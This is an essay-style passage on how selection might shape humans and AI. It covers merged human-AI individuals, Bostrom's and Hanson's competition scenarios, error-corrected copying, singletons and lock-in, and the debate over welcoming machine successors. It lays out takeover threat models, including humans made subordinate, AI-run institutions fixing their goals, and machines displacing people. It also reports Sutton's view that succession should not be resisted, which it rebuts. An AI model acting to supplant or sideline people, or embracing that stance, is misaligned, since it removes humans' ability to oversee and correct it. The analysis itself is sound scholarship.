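For humans, Rainey imagines a scaffold in the form of a law requiring everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Parents already do something like this when they hand down a phone with their apps and subscriptions on it. The AI would not need to enter anyone's eggs or sperm. Rainey considers such a transition "imminently realizable" and worries that states or religious groups would tamper with what children inherit.

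Tying reproduction together gives both partners the same interest. If an AI system can spread only through its users' children, a system that helps a couple raise two children leaves two copies, while one that absorbs so much of their attention that they have only one child leaves one. Selection then favours the helpful system. But if the absorbing system can also spread to strangers and gains three copies that way, it leaves four, and selection favours it even though its users have half as many children.

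James Bull, Ian Molineux and William Rice found the same pattern in 1991 with a virus that infects bacteria without killing them. A form that did little harm to its host outcompeted more harmful forms when the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its daughter cells, but it lost its advantage when the virus could also infect unrelated bacteria.

Today's AI systems spread almost entirely among unrelated people. A company supplies the same model to millions of them and replaces it every few months. If updates each year overwrote half of what was left of a device's inheritance, less than one part in 100 million would remain after a human generation of 27 years. Rainey says that people and their gut bacteria would evolve as a unit if babies got all their bacteria from their mothers and never picked up any from elsewhere. Personal AI is far from meeting that standard, so "imminently" is too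 strong. Even with his law in place, human-AI pairs would evolve only as fast as people have children.

Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a different kind of union in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) reprints their opening, which describes a single worldwide AI system that does not reproduce but may modify its own code. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) explains that people would provide reproduction and energy while the AI served as the informational hub. But selection needs a population, and a single worldwide system would have no rivals. MindBlog interprets the proposal as describing competing cultures, each combined with its own AI, which would supply at least some variation.

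Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sorts these possibilities into three routes:

| Route | How the AI persists | Do human–AI units reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting infrastructure | Developers retrain and update it, but it leaves no offspring | No |
| Separate AI lineages | AI systems copy themselves and form partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners' reproduction becomes linked |
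| Inherited AI | Parents pass it on to their children | Yes |

He uses "autogenic" to mean that the new partner comes from within the lineage it joins, as AI comes from humans. Such offshoots sometimes remain separate instead. In several species, cancer cells have spread beyond the animal they arose in and now pass from one animal to another as a separate lineage. One such cancer has been passing between dogs for thousands of years.

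Most human inventions have neither merged with the human lineage nor started a separate one. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions, but not transitions in individuality. Writing, for example, greatly changed how people live without turning any group of them into an organism. AI could easily change human life as much without causing a transition in individuality.

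Companies might offer a quicker route to merger than families. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* observes that companies compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and decision-making in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to another city and hire new staff around it, and the new company would resemble the old one. A generation could then last months. But such a company could spread even if none of its employees ever had children, so its interests would not match theirs the way a cell's interests match those of its mitochondria. Rainey expects the companies to keep the people who comply best with the AI's routines.

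### The dependent partner

The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondria, which power it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* stresses that evolutionary theory does not guarantee control to the lineage that started the union. Humans could end up like the mitochondria, essential but subordinate, even though they invented AI. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) also mentions that humans could become subcomponents of an entity that AI coordinates.

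Hochberg told the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since many of life's great transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more stable forms of organisation. This is true of cells, but a person who could no longer choose a job or a partner without an AI system's approval would have to give up plans of their own, which a bacterium never had.

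Even mitochondria can be lost from a cell. In 2016, biologists reported that a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* had none. Its ancestors had mitochondria, but lost them after acquiring bacterial genes that did their last essential job. If people's role in a union with machines was to supply energy and labour, machines that ran their own power stations and factories could dispense with people in the same way.

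### Competition without play

If humans and machines did not merge, selection could continue to change both. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a future in which minds can run as software, including uploads (digital copies of human brains), and nobody directs their evolution.

In one of his scenarios, an upload that is slow at arithmetic hires a specialised program to do it. Other programs are better at planning, negotiating and remembering, so uploads hand over those jobs too. Eventually the economy consists of programs that trade services with one another, and no complete mind is left to enjoy what they produce. The civilisation would be more complex than today's and might contain no consciousness.

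In his other scenario, minds remain conscious but give up whatever does not help them compete. Suppose one population spends a tenth of its surplus on games, music and conversation, and so grows by 9% a year, while another works all the time and grows by 10%. If they start equal, the playful population makes up 29% of the total after a century and about 0.01% after a thousand years. Like Lewontin's bacteria, it could still be growing in absolute numbers. But once the two populations have used up all available resources, the total can no longer grow, and every gain by the hard workers shrinks the playful population.

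Bostrom argues that evolution may not continue to produce creatures that feel and play, because it produced them under particular conditions. He does not predict either outcome.

One reason for optimism is that play and art may be useful. Young animals practise fighting by playing, and people may have evolved humour and music partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake. Bostrom recognises this but doubts such displays would remain the best way to prove one's abilities. An employer might instead be able to inspect or test a copy of a digital mind.

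Another reply is that minds that value play could postpone it, working as hard as their rivals until all the resources had owners and then enjoying their share. Carl Shulman made an argument of this kind in a 2012 essay about spreading happiness to the stars. It is persuasive if such minds can avoid changing while they wait. Otherwise, those that gradually lost interest in play would work slightly harder and leave more copies, and few minds might still want to stop working by the time all the resources had owners.

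### The end of abundance

The economist Robin Hanson thinks today's prosperity is temporary. In *This is the Dream Time*, on Overcoming Bias, he observes that people have become richer only because income has grown faster than population. Like Barnett, he thinks physical limits will end this growth. Income that doubled just once a century would multiply by about 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, but only about 10⁷⁰ atoms in the galaxy would be available by then. Once growth ended, people free to have as many descendants as they could support would keep having them until most people lived near subsistence, as their distant ancestors did.

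Settling other planets would not prevent this. If a civilisation expands at a constant speed, the space within its reach grows with the cube of time, so after 10,000 years that space would be growing by only 0.03% a year. A population that grew by 1% a year would soon outgrow it.

Hanson answers the objection that people in rich countries have few children by arguing that some groups grow much faster than the rest, such as the Hutterites, a Christian community in North America. A group of 100,000 that doubled every 25 years would number more than eight billion in about 400 years. This assumes that the children stay in the group and go on having large families. Hutterite women had about ten children each in the mid-twentieth century and now have far fewer. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on any particular group, because over thousands of years whichever groups kept their birth rates high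 would make up more and more of the population.

A reader objected that the essay's assumption of unlimited freedom to reproduce is unlikely to hold, because whoever is in charge will restrict reproduction when it causes problems. Hanson himself makes an exception for strong central controls, so the two disagree mainly about how likely such controls are.

Machines could reach their own version of subsistence much sooner than humans, within decades and in the middle of what Hanson calls the dream time. A human population takes decades to double, but the owner of an AI system can start another copy in minutes if a computer is free. Owners would have a reason to keep adding computers and copies until another copy earned no more than it cost to run.

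Hanson calls it that because wealth lets people survive while acting on beliefs and desires that do not help them leave descendants. His examples include small families and much of what people spend on medicine and education. Measured by descendants alone, a bacterium is more successful than a childless composer. Hanson is describing which habits will last, and he expects humanity's descendants to be poor but "basically happy". Bostrom's scenarios suggest that they might not be happy, since selection would favour happiness only if happy minds worked or reproduced more.

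### Whether emotion and attachment would last

Bostrom and Hanson disagree about whether human feelings would last in digital minds, partly because they imagine different stages of technology. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes an economy of digital minds that are mostly copies of a few hundred very productive people. They work long hours for little more than the cost of running them, but they still fall in love and feel proud or bored, because engineers can copy a brain but not yet redesign one. Bostrom's scenarios begin once engineers can take minds apart. How long human emotion lasted in software would depend heavily on the time between learning to copy brains and learning to redesign them.

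Parents might soon do some of the selecting among biological humans. HedWeb's *Reproductive revolution* predicts that prospective parents will increasingly choose their children's genes based on the genes' likely effects on behaviour and feelings, and calls this "unnatural" selection. This would be a form of breeding. Few parents would knowingly choose a child who could not love them, but they might choose one who grieved less or felt less homesick, and each change could seem harmless. Since people grieve because they were attached to someone, making grief much weaker might also weaken attachment.

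Ordinary natural selection may be working in the opposite direction. Now that contraception is reliable, people who want children have more of them, so genes that make people enjoy looking after babies should spread. By the formula for spreading variants, one that led its carriers to have 50% more children would go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 23 generations, or just over 600 years. Real genes have much smaller effects on the number of children, so the change would be slower, but attachment to children could become stronger in the distant future.

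Machines have no such reason to become attached to their offspring, because a newly copied AI system can do everything the original could and needs no care or teaching. Machines might still need to trust one another, but they could do this without guilt or affection if they could verify each other's programs. Attachment would most likely last in machines if people or other machines kept deliberately selecting for it.

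### Copying without errors

Deliberate selection over very long periods requires something that does not change. Living things can't provide this, since every human child is born with about 70 new mutations. Digital copying can be almost perfect, because computers can detect and repair errors.

The simplest method is to keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose the file holds ten trillion bits, enough for a large AI model, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. If a computer compares the copies once a year, an error survives only when most copies of the same bit have flipped:

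| Copies | Uncorrected errors in the whole file |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million a year |
| 3 | 30 a year |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| 7 | 1 in about 3 billion years |
| 9 | 1 in about 800 trillion years |

Each additional pair of copies makes errors at least tens of thousands of times rarer. Real systems use codes that need much less storage. The table assumes that the copies fail independently, so it doesn't cover a war that destroys every data centre or a person who deliberately edits all the copies.

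If every AI system were an exact copy of one original, both terms of the Price equation would be zero, because the systems would not differ from one another or from their predecessors. The average of every inherited trait would stay the same as long as the exact copying continued. But exact copying ends selection only within a single design. If someone builds a different system that spreads faster, the copies will lose share to it.

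### Singletons and lock-in

To stop selection, someone would have to be able to control every potential competitor. Bostrom calls such a power a singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system, and it might control most aspects of life or only a few dangerous things.

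Bostrom suggests that a singleton could change which traits are fit without stopping all change. In the example of the two populations, a tax that took a tenth of the hard workers' growth would reduce it from 10% to 9%, and playing would no longer be a disadvantage. The singleton could also forbid people to create certain kinds of mind.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could keep an institution's goals in place for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Past regimes changed because rulers died, successors had different ideas and officials disobeyed. An institution run by AI could avoid all three. It could store its goals as complete AI systems that understood them, keep error-corrected copies in many places, and staff itself with systems it had tested for loyalty. If its members disagreed about what a goal meant in a new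 situation, they could restart a copy of an original system and ask it.

Restarting the original guards against drift, but a system from the distant past would know nothing about the present until someone explained it, and whoever wrote the explanation could influence the verdict. A system that kept learning would not need the explanation, but its judgements might drift. Institutions would therefore have to balance stability against adaptability. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in a series of essays about the importance of this century, but he admits in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy".

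Rivalry is a more immediate obstacle, since no singleton exists and states that want one would mostly want to lead it themselves. If one formed through unrestrained competition, its founders would have gone through the selection that Bostrom hoped it would prevent, and might have lost the traits it was supposed to protect. An agreement between several powers would avoid this, but only if each could check what the others were building.

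Expansion into space would make control harder still. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so a government on Earth could not correct a distant colony in time. In *Modern meditations*, an interview with The Generalist, Hanson says he expects scattered, culturally separate colonies to follow today's connected world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could answer that colonies founded by exact copies would not need orders from home. But if there were colonies at 100 billion stars, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking away, about 100,000 would do so. Loyal neighbours who already held the surrounding territory might contain them. A singleton would still find it much easier to set the rules before the first ships left than afterwards.

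The greatest danger of a lock-in is that it might succeed. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a small risk that human-level AI would radically concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions. If that happened while error-corrected AI was taking over the work of soldiers and officials, it might be impossible to undo. Even well-meaning founders could do terrible harm. In 1700, slavery was legal in most of the world and few people in power objected, so a government that permanently fixed the values of that time would have preserved slavery too. Later generations were able to abolish it partly because no earlier generation had been able to make its values permanent.

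A limited singleton, which could prohibit uncontrolled self-copying, for example, and leave other questions open, would carry less of this risk. But whoever had the power to enforce one rule everywhere could use it to enforce others, so people would need ways to remove them. Rulers who can be removed are less able to keep selection in check for a million years.

### Whether to welcome machine successors

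Some thinkers see no need to keep selection in check because they would be glad for machines to take over. Hans Moravec compared humans with South America's marsupials and predicted a quick human defeat, but he was not sad about the prospect. In *Mind Children* (1988), he presented intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Parents hope their children will surpass them, and he thought people should help the machines get started and then retire.

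Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, gave a talk called "AI Succession" in 2023. He said that people should prepare for succession and not resist it, and asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subservient. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to think that succession, whether to AI or to enhanced humans, is inevitable:

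1. Nobody can decide on behalf of humanity as a whole.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest, since fitness and intelligence are different things and people currently decide which AI systems get resources. A working singleton would also refute the first step. But even if all four steps are right, they show only that succession will happen. That is no reason to hasten it, just as the certainty of death is no reason to hasten death. The biologist Thomas Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued similarly in 1893 that ethical progress depends on resisting the struggle for existence rather than imitating it.

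Moravec's side has a better argument, which does not depend on inevitability or fitness. Most people agree that a child matters no less for having been born in another country. If a machine can be happy, love others and care about the truth, it is hard to explain why being made of silicon should make it matter less. Humans will also change. Over hundreds of thousands of years, genetic change and deliberate alteration could produce descendants who have less in common with people today than a machine brought up on human books and conversation would. Someone who can accept those descendants as heirs has little reason to reject the machine.

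This argument is convincing for some possible machines, but it supports welcoming only those that have the valuable qualities. Hendrycks's reply that fitness is not the same as worth applies here, because competition between machines selects the ones that spread. In Bostrom's first scenario, the winners are highly intelligent but feel nothing, so humanity would have left the world to machines that could not enjoy it. Nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious, and a machine trained on human writing would probably describe its happiness convincingly whether or not it felt any.

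The comparison with children also leaves out the people alive when machines take over. Children usually take over as their parents grow old, and most parents are content with this, but they would not be if the children took the house and food their parents still needed, however talented the children were. Machines could succeed humans gradually, as people chose to have fewer children, or by making food too expensive for people to buy. The philosophical argument for worthy successors justifies at most the first kind of succession.

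Defenders of human control also have to answer Sutton's question. If machines became conscious, keeping them permanently obedient could be a serious injustice, and a singleton that enforced it might do more harm than any past empire. Defenders need a better reason than that humans come first because they are human. One is that people do not yet know what they would be handing the world to, and could not take it back.

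Supporters of succession might object that every year of delay is a year without the flourishing civilisation they hope for. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that settling the universe later would mean losing an enormous number of possible lives. But because the universe will last so long, he concluded that reducing the risk of losing its future altogether by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. His figure depends on counting possible future people as heavily as living ones, which many philosophers reject. But if possible future people count for less, less is lost by waiting, so on either view there is time to find out what the successors would be like.
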